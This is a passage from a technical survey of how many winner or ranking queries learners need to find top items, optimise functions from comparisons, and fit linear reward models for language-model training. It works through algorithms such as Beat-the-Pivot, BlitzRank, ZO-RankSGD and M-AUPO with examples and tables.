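With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 76,000 winner queries or 15,200 top-five queries, about 2.5 times the figures for finding the best item.

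The difference is so small because of how the algorithm Beat-the-Pivot works. It finds a near-best item, the pivot, and puts it in every group with k − 1 other items. From the answers it estimates how often each item beats the pivot, and it sorts the list by those estimates. Two items that never appear in the same group can still be ordered, because both have been compared with the pivot. A learner looking for the best item has to compare every item with a strong one anyway, so sorting adds only the requirement that all n estimates be accurate at once, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(n/δ).

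The lower bounds match these counts for symmetric algorithms, whose results don't depend on how the items are labelled. The target is slightly different from before. The final order may swap two items only if their weights differ by less than ε, with weights scaled so that the best item has weight 1.

Both results assume that the learner adapts its questions. *Optimal Sample Complexity of M-wise Data for Top-K Ranking* (Jang, Kim, Suh and Oh, 2017) studies a learner that can't do this and instead receives full Plackett–Luce rankings of randomly chosen sets. The number of rankings it needs to identify the top items also falls as 1/k, so the saving comes from the rankings and doesn't require choosing the sets adaptively.

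### Ordering items that rarely win

Winner feedback is much weaker when the learner has to show the same set every time. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study this case in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*. They assume the labeller adds independent random noise to each item's utility and ranks the items by the results. The noise may have any log-concave distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution and the noise that produces the Plackett–Luce model. The learner doesn't know the distribution, only an upper limit V on its variance.

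With full rankings, this limited knowledge is enough. If two utilities differ by ε, the better item ranks higher with probability at least

$$\frac12+\frac12\min\left(\frac23,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\right).$$

Plackett–Luce noise has variance π²/6, so for the five drafts, whose utilities are 0.69 apart, the formula guarantees a probability of at least 0.61. The true probability is 0.67, so the learner loses fairly little by not knowing the shape of the noise. When ε is small, it needs at most on the order of V/ε² rankings, ignoring logarithmic factors.

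When the labeller names only the winner, the number of queries needed also depends on the win probability of the item least likely to win. Among the five drafts, the labeller names Y or Z in only 3 answers out of 31, and the other 28 give no information about which of the two is better. If the list had ten drafts, with weights that kept halving, the last two would win 3 times in 1,023. A full ranking always includes the order of the last two drafts.

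This result and the one for Beat-the-Pivot define ε differently, which explains why they seem to conflict. Beat-the-Pivot sorts a list from winners, and the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on how rarely the weakest items win. Saha and Gopalan measure differences in weight. Y and Z have weights of 0.125 and 0.0625, so at ε = 0.1 the learner is allowed to swap them. Alovisetti and colleagues measure differences in utility, so Y and Z are as far apart as V and W, and the learner has to get both pairs right. If it were free to choose its sets, it could show Y and Z on their own.

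### If large sets are no harder to judge

The finding that k doesn't affect the number of winner queries needed depends on Plackett–Luce noise. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2021), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Active Ranking from Multi-wise Comparisons*, instead assume a fixed error rate of ⅓ for sets of any size. Finding the best item then takes on the order of n/k winner queries, apart from a factor that depends on δ and a very slowly growing factor in k.

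For 100 items in sets of ten at δ = 0.05, (n/k)·ln(1/δ) is 30, compared with 30,000 under Plackett–Luce. The difference comes entirely from assuming a fixed error rate. In the base list from the lower bound, the best item wins a set of ten only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent under that assumption. Ren and colleagues point out that a learner can repeat a query until the most frequent answer is reliable, but with near-ties the number of repeats grows in proportion to k, which cancels the saving from larger sets.

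Even in this favourable model, winner-only feedback needs more queries than full rankings to find the s best of n items, because each answer names only one item. If the labeller makes no mistakes and each query shows k items, winner-only feedback takes on the order of n/k + s queries, while full rankings take on the order of n/k. With n = 100, k = 10 and s = 20, these expressions equal 30 and 10.

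Noisy winner queries also save nothing over pairwise comparisons when the learner wants the whole list in order. Swapping two neighbours in the true order changes the correct answer to a winner query only if both are in the set and nothing better is. No set can meet that condition for more than one pair, so each query can test at most one of the n − 1 pairs of neighbours. Each pair needs about log(n/δ) tests before the learner can trust the whole order, so the total is about n·log(n/δ) queries, the same as with pairwise comparisons. A full ranking can test up to k − 1 pairs per query.

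The table lists the order of growth for fixed δ under each assumption, omitting factors that grow more slowly than log k.

| Errors | Task | Winner of k | Full ranking of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | Best item | n/ε² | n/(kε²) |
| Plackett–Luce | Whole order | (n/ε²)·log n | (n/(kε²))·log n |
| Fixed rate of ⅓ | Best item | n/k | n/k |
| Fixed rate of ⅓ | Whole order | n·log n | at most (n/k)·log n |
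| None | Best item | n/k | n/k |
| None | Whole order | n·log n/log k | n·log n/(k·log k) |

Real labellers probably fall between the two noise models. Their choices are close to the fixed-rate model when they can pick out one good answer among nine poor ones, and close to Plackett–Luce when all ten answers are good. A pilot study can show which model is closer. If labellers agree on the winner of ten items about as often as on the better of two, larger sets will save queries even without rankings.

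### When the labeller makes no mistakes

Without errors, each query in a knockout rules out all the items shown except the winner, so the learner finds the best of n items in at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{n-1}{k-1}\right\rceil$$

queries, or 11 for 100 items in sets of ten. Agrawal and colleagues prove this bound for BlitzRank, their algorithm for full rankings, but the argument uses only the winners. Rankings become useful when the learner wants more than one item.

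In a well-known puzzle, someone has 25 horses, can race five at a time without a stopwatch, and wants to find the three fastest. The first five races are heats that include every horse once, and the sixth is between the five heat winners. The winner of the sixth race is the fastest horse. Only five others can still be second or third: the second and third horses from the fastest horse's heat, the runner-up in the sixth race, the horse that came second to that runner-up in their heat, and the third-placed horse in the sixth race. A seventh race between these five determines second and third place. The other 19 horses are ruled out because at least three horses are known to be faster than each of them, even though each has never raced against most of the field.

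BlitzRank applies the same reasoning to any list. It records every pairwise order derived from the query results and adds those that follow by transitivity. An item is resolved once its order relative to every other item is known, and the search stops when the top s items are all resolved. Until then, each query shows the unresolved items with the fewest known superiors, and ties go to the items with the fewest known inferiors. On the 25 horses, this rule finds the seven-race solution without using any information specific to the puzzle.

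For s > 1 there is no proof that the algorithm is this efficient in general. The proven limit is n(n − 1)/2 queries, which is no better than asking about every pair separately. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that the true count is of order

$$\frac{n-1}{k-1}+\frac{s-1}{k-1}\log_k s ,$$

where the first term covers finding the leading candidates and the second covers sorting them out. In their simulations, with n from 100 to 800 and k from 5 to 50, the number of queries stayed within a factor of 1.25 of this expression. For the ten best of a hundred it gives 12 queries with sets of ten and 5.6 with sets of twenty. The language models that ranked documents for BlitzRank needed 13.4 and 6.6 rounds, so the formula also held up fairly well outside the simulations.

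The models' answers sometimes formed cycles when combined. BlitzRank treats the items in a cycle as tied and ranks them as a group. This handles labellers who consistently can't separate certain items, but it gives little protection against random errors. If the labeller wrongly places the best item below several others and no later answer creates a cycle, the algorithm does not repeat the query. Under Plackett–Luce noise, a reliable result depends on the repeated queries that BlitzRank avoids.

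## Optimising over a continuous space with winners and rankings

In a continuous space, the learner moves to new points after nearly every round, whereas in a fixed list it can show the same item hundreds of times. An answer is therefore useful mainly because it shows how the objective changes around the current point w. Comparing the opposite points w ± γu, as in Batched-NGD, indicates whether the objective increases or decreases along u. A winner or a ranking can provide this information for several directions at once, and the number of directions depends on where the learner places the points and how the labeller errs.

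### A winner among the corners of a cube

Saha and colleagues adapt Batched-NGD to winner feedback in an algorithm called Battling-NGD. With k = 8, one round works as follows.

1. The learner draws three random directions u₁, u₂ and u₃ of equal length.
2. It shows the labeller the eight points w ± γu₁ ± γu₂ ± γu₃, one for each choice of signs. These are the corners of a tiny, slightly skewed cube centred on w.
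3. The labeller returns the corner with the lowest cost.
4. The learner looks at the winner's three neighbours, the corners that differ from it in one sign. The winner beat each of them, so the learner knows which way the cost falls along all three directions.
5. It averages the three directions with their signs, takes a step downhill and compares the new point with the best so far.

Suppose the cost changes at rates 2, −1 and 0.5 along u₁, u₂ and u₃. For a small γ, the corner with signs (−, +, −) has the lowest cost, 3.5γ below the cost at w. Its neighbours all have higher costs, at +0.5γ, −1.5γ and −2.5γ relative to w. The learner concludes that the cost rises along u₁ and u₃ and falls along u₂.

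The winner also beat the other four corners, but those results add no information, because if reversing any one sign raises the function value, reversing two or three raises it further. The seven derived pairs therefore give only three usable signs, the most that an answer with eight possible values can determine. In general, the winner among k points gives log₂ k signs, rounded down, so showing fifteen points is no better than showing eight. This reduces the number of rounds for a smooth convex function to order dβD/(ε log₂ k).

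The three signed directions add up to the line from w to the winning corner, so the learner steps towards the winner and beyond it. The published version gives each direction a length of 1/√(log₂ k), which keeps the corners about γ away from w, but the theorem's step size doesn't account for these shorter directions. By the inequality used earlier for batches, an implementation has to make the step √(log₂ k) times longer. Otherwise, the number of rounds falls only by a factor of √(log₂ k).

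The learner could instead arrange the eight points as four opposite pairs and ask about each pair separately, which gives four signs. The table compares the two schemes at d = 100 and ε = 0.01, using the same inequality and assuming a labeller who makes no mistakes. The counts include the comparison in step 5.

| Scheme | Rounds | Queries | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 7,800 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
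| Four pairs | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Winner of 8 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 26,000 |

Winner feedback needs about half as many queries as batches of four pairs, but a third more rounds and a third more reading. This disadvantage grows quickly with larger sets, because one winner query over 64 points gives six signs, while comparing the same points in separate pairs gives 32. With four points, both schemes give two signs, but winner feedback takes one question instead of two.

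### Why larger sets help here but not under Plackett–Luce

Saha and colleagues explain that this saving is consistent with the worst-case results for fixed lists under Plackett–Luce noise, because their labeller picks the best corner with a fixed probability, however close the costs are. A Plackett–Luce labeller who saw eight corners with nearly equal costs would pick each about one time in eight.

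If Battling-NGD used such a labeller, the chance that a corner wins would be proportional to the exponential of its utility. For a small cube, the utility is a sum of three terms, one for each direction. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the winner's three signs are independent. Each sign is correct with the same probability as a Bradley–Terry comparison of two opposite points along that direction.

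So the answer still contains three signs, but each is less reliable than the sign from a single pair. To keep the corners at distance γ from w, the learner has to shorten each direction by a factor of √3, which brings the costs closer together. If a labeller would judge a pair at distance γ correctly 57.4 per cent of the time, each of the three signs is correct only 54.3 per cent of the time (assuming the same slope in every direction). The value of a noisy sign grows with the square of its advantage over guessing, so three signs with an advantage of 0.043 are worth the same as one with an advantage of 0.074. Learning the winner of eight corners is therefore worth the same as one comparison of an opposite pair. With 16 or 64 corners, the lower reliability of each sign again cancels the gain from having more signs.

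Anyone using Battling-NGD has to decide which model describes the labeller. The fixed-error model is even harder to defend here than for Batched-NGD, because the points in the theorem are still closer together. That model might suit a computer program that can order function values but not report them.

### The experiment in 32 dimensions

Saha and colleagues compared feedback from a single pair per round, a batch of six pairs and the winner of six points, in 32 dimensions. They tested two functions, the squared distance from the origin and 3 + Σ sin xᵢ, starting with every coordinate at 0.5. On both functions the batch converged fastest, followed by winner feedback and then the single pair. They report the results only as curves, so the differences are hard to quantify.

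The theory predicts this order. Six points are too few to fill a three-dimensional cube, so the algorithm uses only four of them and gets two signs. The three schemes yield six, two and one signs per round, but they require reading twelve, four and two points, which is two points per sign in every case. The experiment confirms that larger batches and sets reduce the number of rounds, but it gives no evidence that they reduce the amount of reading.

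In a second test, on the function ‖x‖² + ½‖x‖₁², they varied the number of pairs and the size of the set. The number of rounds fell in proportion to the number of pairs in a batch, but only logarithmically with the size of the set. The algorithms converged even on the two of the three functions that the theorems don't cover. The sine function isn't convex, and ‖x‖² + ½‖x‖₁² has kinks wherever a coordinate is zero.

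### From a ranking to a direction

Tang and colleagues published ZO-RankSGD in 2023 and describe it as the first algorithm of this kind to use rankings with a convergence guarantee. The learner draws k random directions ξ₁, …, ξₖ from a normal distribution, shows the points w + γξᵢ and receives the best m in order. It then builds a graph with an arrow between any two points whose order can be inferred from the ranking, so the arrows are the derived pairs. For each arrow, it subtracts the better point's direction from the worse point's, and it averages these differences to estimate which way is uphill.

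This average is a weighted sum of the k directions. The weight on each point's direction is the point's losses minus its wins, divided by the number of arrows. A top-three ranking of five points has nine arrows. The best point has four wins and no losses, so its direction gets a weight of −4/9. The second gets −2/9, the third gets 0, and the two unranked points get 3/9 each. The learner can compute the weights from the ranking without building the graph.

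Ranking more points helps because the random sideways parts of their directions partly cancel. When the labeller names only the winner, that point's direction has a weight of −1 however many points are shown, and nothing cancels its sideways part. When the labeller ranks the top m of a large set, each ranked point has a weight of about 1/m. The variance bound proved by Tang and colleagues therefore has a term of order d/(km), which shrinks as the learner shows more points, and a term of order d/m, which shrinks only if the labeller ranks more of them.

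The next table shows the effect for eight points as the number of separate opposite pairs, at the same distance from w, that would locate the uphill direction equally well. The calculation assumes many dimensions and a γ small enough to ignore curvature. The last column applies when the points are nearly tied.

| Answer about eight points | Worth if the labeller never errs | Worth under Plackett–Luce noise |
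|---|---|---|
| Four opposite pairs | 4 | 4 |
| Winner, cube corners | 3 | 1 |
| Winner, random points | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Top 2, random points | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Top 4, random points | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Full ranking, random points | 9.3 | 5.3 |

The middle column uses ZO-RankSGD's weights, and the last column gives all the information in the answer. The weights recover 88 per cent of that information for a full ranking and at least 97 per cent for the shorter answers.

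With a perfect labeller, eight random points are slightly better than the corners of a cube, even for winner feedback. Ranking more places raises the value much faster than adding points. A top-three ranking of eight points is worth about as much as picking the best of 32. When answers are noisy, opposite pairs do better than all but the longest rankings, because the two points in an opposite pair are further apart than two random points at the same distance from w and so are easier for the labeller to choose between.

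Tang and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient the algorithm encounters in T rounds has an expected length of order √(d/T). This holds for non-convex functions, but it guarantees only a point where the cost is nearly flat, which may not be the minimum. The rate doesn't improve with k or m. Tang and colleagues also suggest using winner queries to choose the step size. The labeller sees the current point and the points reached by steps of different lengths, and picks the best. If the current point wins, none of those steps would have helped.

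### Do rankings match function values?

*Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm* (Ye, 2025) gives bounds with explicit constants for a simpler method. The labeller ranks k random points around w. The learner averages the directions of the best quarter, subtracts the average of the worst quarter and moves in the resulting direction. The method uses only which points are in each of these quarters, not their order within it.

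The setting is stochastic, which means that each round's ranking reflects a random sample, such as one user or one prompt, while the learner wants to minimise the average cost over all samples. If G² is an upper limit on the mean squared gradient of a sample's cost, the number of points the labeller must rank in total is of order

$$\frac{d\,\beta\,G^2}{\alpha^2\,\varepsilon}\ \text{ (strongly convex)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d\,\beta\,G^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ (not convex)} .$$

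In the first formula ε is the gap in objective value, and in the second it is the average squared length of the gradient. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, with the other constants equal to one, the first formula gives 10,000 points, or 200 rounds if each ranking covers 50. Larger rankings therefore reduce the number of rounds but not the total number of points that have to be read.

Ye points out that the best known bounds for methods that see function values have the same form. This is plausible for a single round. The function is nearly linear over a small region, where a long ranking of random points contains about 95 per cent of the information that exact values would provide about the uphill direction. Splitting the ranking into quarters keeps 81 per cent.

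Across rounds, however, the proof uses the length of each sample's gradient, and in both theorems the learner multiplies each step by this length. A ranking shows which points a user prefers but not how strongly, so the learner can't calculate it.

An example in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) shows that the missing gradient lengths can matter. Suppose the learner is setting one dial. When the dial goes up by one, the cost rises by 3 for half the users and falls by 1 for the other half. The average cost rises, so the dial should go down. Now suppose the changes are a rise of 1 and a fall of 3. Every user ranks every set of settings as before, but the dial should now go up, so no number of error-free rankings can distinguish the two cases. For stochastic problems, the claim that rankings are as good as values therefore holds only if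 the learner has another source for the gradient lengths. This matters less when every ranking reflects the same cost function, because the missing length then affects only how far the learner moves.

Labelling errors can solve this problem. If users answer with Bradley–Terry noise, they express stronger preferences more consistently, so the learner can infer preference strength from their answers. Suppose the learner proposes raising the dial by 0.1. In the first case, the users who would lose 0.3 reject the change 57.4 per cent of the time, and those who would gain 0.1 reject it 47.5 per cent of the time. The average rejection rate is above half, so the learner correctly concludes that the change is bad. In the second case, the average falls below half.

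One step of Ye's proof also needs repair because it assumes that a quarter of draws from a standard normal distribution exceed 2, when only about 2 per cent do. A threshold of 0.5 would work and seems to change only the constants.

### What a ranking adds to opposite pairs

ZO-RankSGD and Ye's method treat the cost as nearly linear around w. Comparing opposite points, w + x and w − x, doesn't require this assumption because curvature cancels within the pair, but it doesn't cancel when points from different pairs are compared. Pan and colleagues work out how much of a full ranking the learner can still use. They write the cost around w as the sum of a constant, a slope term and an unknown even part, which takes the same value at x and −x. Every quadratic function has exactly this form.

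The paper's simplest example has two opposite pairs in the plane, ±x₁ = (±1, 0) and ±x₂ = (0, ±1). The labeller ranks them −x₂, −x₁, x₁, x₂ from lowest to highest objective value. Taken separately, the two pairs show only that both components of the gradient are positive, which narrows its direction to a quarter of the circle. Gradients proportional to (2, 1) and (1, 2) would both fit.

The ranking also shows which direction has the steeper slope. If we mark the costs on a line and join each pair with a segment, the segment's length is twice the slope along that pair's direction. The unknown curvature shifts the segment along the line but doesn't change its length. In this ranking, the segment for x₁ lies entirely inside the segment for x₂, so the second segment is longer and the slope along x₂ is steeper. This rules out (2, 1) and halves the range of possible directions, even though the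 learner knows nothing about the curvature.

Pan and colleagues compare three ways to use the same ranking. Each produces the set of gradient directions that remain possible.

- Mirror uses only the sign from each opposite pair.
- Reverse adds the comparisons of length that follow when one segment lies inside another.
- Full keeps a direction only if some set of curvature values would explain the entire ranking.

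Full can rule out directions that Reverse allows. In the three-pair example, the segments for the first and third pairs lie side by side inside the segment for the second. Reverse establishes that the second segment is longer than either of the others. Full establishes that it is at least as long as both together, so the slope along the second direction must be at least the sum of the other two. Reverse therefore allows slopes in the proportion 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, but Full rules them out.

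### How much the extra constraints save

The savings depend on how much curvature varies over the sphere of points at distance γ from w. Pan and colleagues measure this by the relative shell variation τ, the difference between the largest and smallest values of the even part on the sphere, divided by γ times the length of the gradient g. For a quadratic it is

$$\tau=\frac{\gamma\,(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})}{2\,\|g\|},$$

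where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest curvatures in any direction. Strong curvature does no harm if it is equal in every direction, because it then slides all the segments by the same amount.

Let ε be the error in the gradient's direction, in radians. If τ is at most a small constant times ε/√d, Reverse needs about

$$d+\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$$

points in a single round, apart from logarithmic factors. Mirror needs on the order of d/ε. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 200 and 10,000.

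The square root comes from the number of comparisons available. Two gradient directions that differ by an angle ε give different signs for only about a fraction ε of pairs. The learner needs on the order of d such pairs to rule out all the wrong directions, so it needs about d/ε comparisons. With B pairs, Reverse can compare the lengths of about B²/2 combinations of segments. It needs B²ε to be of order d, so B can be as small as √(d/ε). The term d remains because the gradient has d components. No method that uses one round of rankings can do much better, even if it knows that the curvature is equal in all directions.

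This advantage disappears when the curvature can be arbitrarily large relative to the gradient, because the segments then lie so far apart that none is inside another, and the ranking contains no usable information beyond the signs. A large enough scale separates the segments even if the curvatures in different directions differ by only 2 per cent.

A simulation with such functions shows how gradual the change is. Pan and colleagues tested 384 cases at each level of variation, in 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, and counted how often they could prove that Reverse had narrowed the possible directions further than Mirror had.

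| Variation over the unit sphere | Cases with a proven gain, out of 384 |
|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | 384 |
| 0.1 | 375 |
| 1 | 341 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

The learner doesn't need to know τ to use Reverse, but it can't check from the rankings whether τ is small enough for the guarantee to hold.

### The ridge-regression tests

The theory doesn't establish whether knowing the direction more accurately at one point speeds up a whole search. Pan and colleagues tested this on their two ridge-regression tasks, the aerofoil task with six parameters and a concrete-strength task with nine. In each update the learner ranked 8d points to find a direction, then ranked 13 possible step lengths, so eight updates took 16 rounds.

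When all three methods used the same random directions and settings, Full finished with a gap about 26 per cent smaller than Mirror's on the concrete task. The aerofoil results were inconclusive. In a larger test with 128 runs and each method tuned separately, Reverse's average final gap was 0.175 times Mirror's on the aerofoil task and 0.417 times on the concrete task. This test also added momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, so the larger advantage may come partly from tuning and momentum rather than the extra constraints alone. Full showed no established improvement over Reverse in any test. The comparisons between pairs of segments seem to provide most of the benefit.

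In another 128 runs, Reverse finished with 0.378 and 0.667 times the gap of a version of ZO-RankSGD that takes steps of a fixed length. Reverse took four rounds to bring the gap down to 3 per cent of its starting value, while the original ZO-RankSGD took 5.1 on the aerofoil task and 5.7 on the concrete task. Reverse needs more computation, at 47 and 62 milliseconds per search compared with less than 4. The researchers estimate that it is faster overall once each round of answers takes longer than about 35 to 39 milliseconds. Any human labeller is far slower than that, but the first ranking in each update covered 48 or 72 points, and a computer produced it by sorting exact function values. The smaller gaps also did not lead to a comparable improvement in the fitted formulas' predictions on new data.

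### When answers become random near the minimum

As the learner approaches the minimum, the slope flattens and the differences in objective value shrink. Under Bradley–Terry noise, these smaller differences make the labeller's answers less reliable and closer to random guesses.

Suppose the gradient has length 1 in 100 dimensions, and the learner compares opposite points at distance γ = 0.1. Their objective values typically differ by 0.02, and the labeller is right 50.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote needs about 27,000 independent answers to settle one such comparison with 95 per cent confidence, and 2.7 million once the gradient has shrunk to 0.1. The learner can do better by asking about a new direction each time instead of repeating a comparison. It then needs about 6,400 times as many comparisons as with a perfect labeller when the gradient has length 1. This multiple grows a hundredfold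 each time the gradient shrinks by a factor of ten, so it is 640,000 at length 0.1.

Moving the points further apart makes the answers more reliable, but the learner then measures the slope over a wider region, where curvature distorts it. Chen and colleagues work out the best compromise for comparisons between w and a nearby point w + hu. The learner can estimate the rate at which the labeller's choice probability changes around w, which under Bradley–Terry noise is a quarter of the gradient. An estimate from one answer has variance of order d²/h², and averaging N answers reduces it to d²/(Nh²). The distortion from curvature is of order h. To reduce both errors to ε, the learner needs h of order ε and N of order d²/ε⁴. If the curvature itself changes smoothly, much of the distortion cancels between opposite directions, leaving a term of order h². The learner can then use h of order √ε, and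 N falls to order d²/ε³.

No method based on comparisons can improve on these orders, even if it knows the exact form of the noise. The table gives their values at d = 10, ignoring constants.

| Labeller's errors | Order of comparisons | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a fixed rate | d·ln(1/ε) | 23 | 46 |
| Bradley–Terry, curvature changes smoothly | d²/ε³ | 100,000 | 100 million |
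| Bradley–Terry, gradient changes smoothly | d²/ε⁴ | 1 million | 10 billion |

ε measures slightly different errors under the two noise models. With a fixed error rate, the learner can estimate only the direction of the gradient, so ε is the error in a unit vector. Under Bradley–Terry noise, ε is the error in the scaled gradient, so as the gradient shrinks, the learner has to reduce ε in proportion to know the direction equally well. Even in the better case, a gradient half as long takes eight times as many comparisons.

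Chen and colleagues use these estimates in a gradient method that needs d²/ε⁵ or d²/ε⁶ comparisons to reach a point where the scaled gradient is at most ε. For a strongly convex function, a gap of ε in function value corresponds to a gradient of order √ε, so reaching that gap takes d²/ε^2.5 comparisons at the better of the two rates. This is somewhat worse than the 1/ε² dependence of methods designed for convex functions, but Chen and colleagues' method also works for functions that aren't convex.

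Rankings reduce these figures without changing their form. Under Plackett–Luce noise, a full ranking of eight nearly tied points is worth about 5.3 opposite pairs, so using such rankings divides the number of queries by about five, whatever the value of ε.

The larger savings from Reverse depend on a small query distance, which makes a Bradley–Terry labeller unreliable. With d = 100, ε = 0.01, a gradient of length 1 and curvatures that differ by 1, γ could be at most 0.002 even if the constant in the condition on τ were as large as one. The slope would then change the cost by at most 0.004 between any two of the points, and the labeller would order opposite points correctly at most 50.1 per cent of the time.

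Pan and colleagues found a milder version of this conflict on two logistic-regression tasks, where the cost isn't exactly a slope plus an even part. With a little noise in the scores, their uncertainty about the gradient's direction shrank as they reduced the query distance from 1/4 to 1/32, then grew again at 1/128.

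## Learning a reward function from rankings

A language model has to answer prompts that no labeller has seen, so the learner needs a reward function that can score any answer to any prompt. Developers then train the model to give answers with high scores. A ranking of answers to one prompt is useful here only if the learner can infer something from it about other prompts.

Most of the theory achieves this with the kind of linear reward that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used for trajectories. Each answer a to a prompt x has d known features φ(x, a), and its reward is

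$$r(x,a)=\theta^\top\phi(x,a),$$

where the weights θ are unknown but the same for every prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that the features usually come from a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The learner then fits only a new last layer. The developers of InstructGPT trained the rest of the network as well, which the theory leaves out.

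Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, with weights 2 and −1. An answer with features (0.8, 0.3) has a reward of 1.3, and one with features (0.5, 0.1) has a reward of 0.9. Comparing them gives the learner information about the weights along the difference between their features, (0.3, 0.2). Comparisons on other prompts constrain the same two weights, so the number of queries can depend on the number of features, d, instead of the number of prompts.

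In each round, a random prompt arrives, the learner shows at most k answers to it, and a Plackett–Luce labeller ranks them all. After T rounds, the learned policy gives each prompt the answer with the highest estimated reward, and its suboptimality gap is an average over prompts.

### Guarantees that got worse with longer rankings

Three earlier analyses covered rankings of k answers, and in all three the guarantee gets weaker as k grows.

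Zhu and colleagues study a fixed dataset of ranked answers. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, start with a set of prompts, each with its own list of k answers, and decide how often to send each list to the labeller. Their method, Dope, computes the best proportion of queries for each list before any labels arrive. With ten features it needs at most 55 different lists, however many prompts there are. Choosing the proportions matters when few lists involve a certain feature. If only one list in a thousand does, sampling the lists evenly would spend only one query in a thousand on that feature.

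*Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) lets the learner choose which k of N answers to show. There are 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers from a hundred, so its algorithm, DopeWolfe, searches among randomly drawn subsets.

The next table gives the three bounds as Lee and colleagues list them, and the number of queries each implies. Prediction error measures how far the estimated rewards are from the true ones, so its ε is not the same as the ε for suboptimality.

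| Source | What it bounds | Order of the bound | Queries to reach ε | Increase from k = 2 to k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Suboptimality gap | k²√(d/T) | k⁴d/ε² | 256 times |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Prediction error | k³d/√T | k⁶d²/ε² | 4,096 times |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | Prediction error | k³d/√T | k⁶d²/ε² | 4,096 times |

All three bounds also contain a factor e^B, where B is the largest length that θ may have.

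Longer rankings can't really increase the error this much, so the bound's growth with k must come from the proofs. A learner that receives a ranking of eight answers could pick two of them at random before looking at the ranking, keep their order and discard the rest. Under Plackett–Luce, that order is an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison, so the smaller pairwise bound would apply. Zhu and colleagues measure error by averaging over all pairs in each set, and choosing a pair at random gives the same average.

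A minor term in Lee and colleagues' analysis shows how such factors arise. Their proof needs a lower bound on the information a ranking gives about one pair of answers. On a scale where comparing the pair separately counts as 0.25, a ranking of ten equally good answers gives an average of 0.079 for each of its 45 pairs. The total is 3.5, equivalent to 14 separate comparisons, which agrees with the earlier information count. The proof assumes the least likely outcome at every stage, which leaves 0.005 for the pair before a further reduction for unequal rewards. It also counts no information from the other 44 pairs.

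### Whole rankings, pairs and missing answers

Zhu and colleagues also compare the two losses for fitting a ranking, the Plackett–Luce loss and the rank-breaking loss that InstructGPT used. Both converge on the true weights, and with enough data the Plackett–Luce loss has the smaller variance. This agrees with the efficiencies calculated earlier, which imply that for equally good answers the choice of loss changes the number of rankings needed by at most a third. The choice cannot affect how that number grows with d or ε.

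The dataset's contents can matter much more. If a kind of answer appears in very few comparisons, it may win them by luck and get an estimated reward that is far too high. A policy that picks the highest estimate will favour that answer. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which such a policy has an expected gap of at least 0.1, however large the dataset is.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the learner's estimate for answers that the data cover poorly. This reduces the gap to order √(d/T) for pairs, provided that the dataset covers the best answers well enough. Longer rankings would not solve the problem if they also left those answers out. A learner that chooses what to show can avoid the problem by querying answers whose estimates are uncertain.

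### How M-AUPO chooses answers

Lee and colleagues take this approach in M-AUPO, short for Maximizing Average Uncertainty for Preference Optimization. Each round works as follows.

1. A prompt arrives, and the learner finds the pair of answers whose comparison would be most informative.
2. It adds one answer at a time, always the one that raises the set's uncertainty score the most. It stops at k answers, or earlier if every remaining answer would lower the score.
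3. The labeller ranks the set.
4. The learner updates its estimate of θ and a matrix H, which records how much information it has in each direction.

With the rank-breaking loss, the score of a set S is

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\{a,b\}\subseteq S}p_{ab}(1-p_{ab})\,z_{ab}^\top H^{-1}z_{ab},$$

where z is the difference between the features of a and b, and p is the estimated probability that the labeller prefers a. A pair counts for more if the outcome is hard to predict and if its difference points in a direction that earlier answers have not covered.

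Suppose there are two features, and H has the entry 4 for the first and 1 for the second, because the learner already knows more about the first. Four answers with equal estimated rewards have features (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The learner starts with the last two, which differ only in the second feature and together have a score of 0.5. Adding a third answer raises the score to 0.54, and adding the fourth raises it to 0.63.

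The score is an average per answer, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. When the estimated rewards are equal, the score equals a quarter of the answers' total squared distance from their mean, measured with H⁻¹, so adding an answer never lowers it. The learner leaves answers out only when its reward estimates confidently predict how they would compare with the others.

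The rule doesn't check whether a new answer repeats one already in the set. In the example, adding a second answer with features (0, 1) would raise the score to 0.67, more than adding either of the two remaining answers. Under Plackett–Luce, ranking a near-copy does provide more evidence, but with real labellers the model is least reliable on near-copies, so a practical version of the rule should probably remove duplicates first.

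To approximate the average over possible rankings that the Plackett–Luce loss requires, Lee and colleagues used five simulated rankings per set.

In step 4, the learner takes a single gradient step for each derived pair, or for each place under the Plackett–Luce loss, instead of refitting the whole history. The step is smaller in directions where H is large, because there is already plenty of evidence there. The time per round therefore stays the same as the history grows, whereas a full refit would take longer each round.

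### Why the gap shrinks with k

The proof shows that the reward the policy loses on any prompt is at most the learner's uncertainty about how the best answer compares with the chosen one, multiplied by the error in θ on the same scale. This error is of order √d.

The uncertainty shrinks because the learner can only be surprised so often. If every set has k answers, the scores f(S), each multiplied by k, add up to at most order d over all rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. The average score is then at most of order d/(kT). M-AUPO starts each set from the most uncertain pair and never lowers the score, so that pair's score obeys the same limit. Taking the square root gives an uncertainty of √(d/(kT)), and multiplying by √d gives the leading term of the guarantee:

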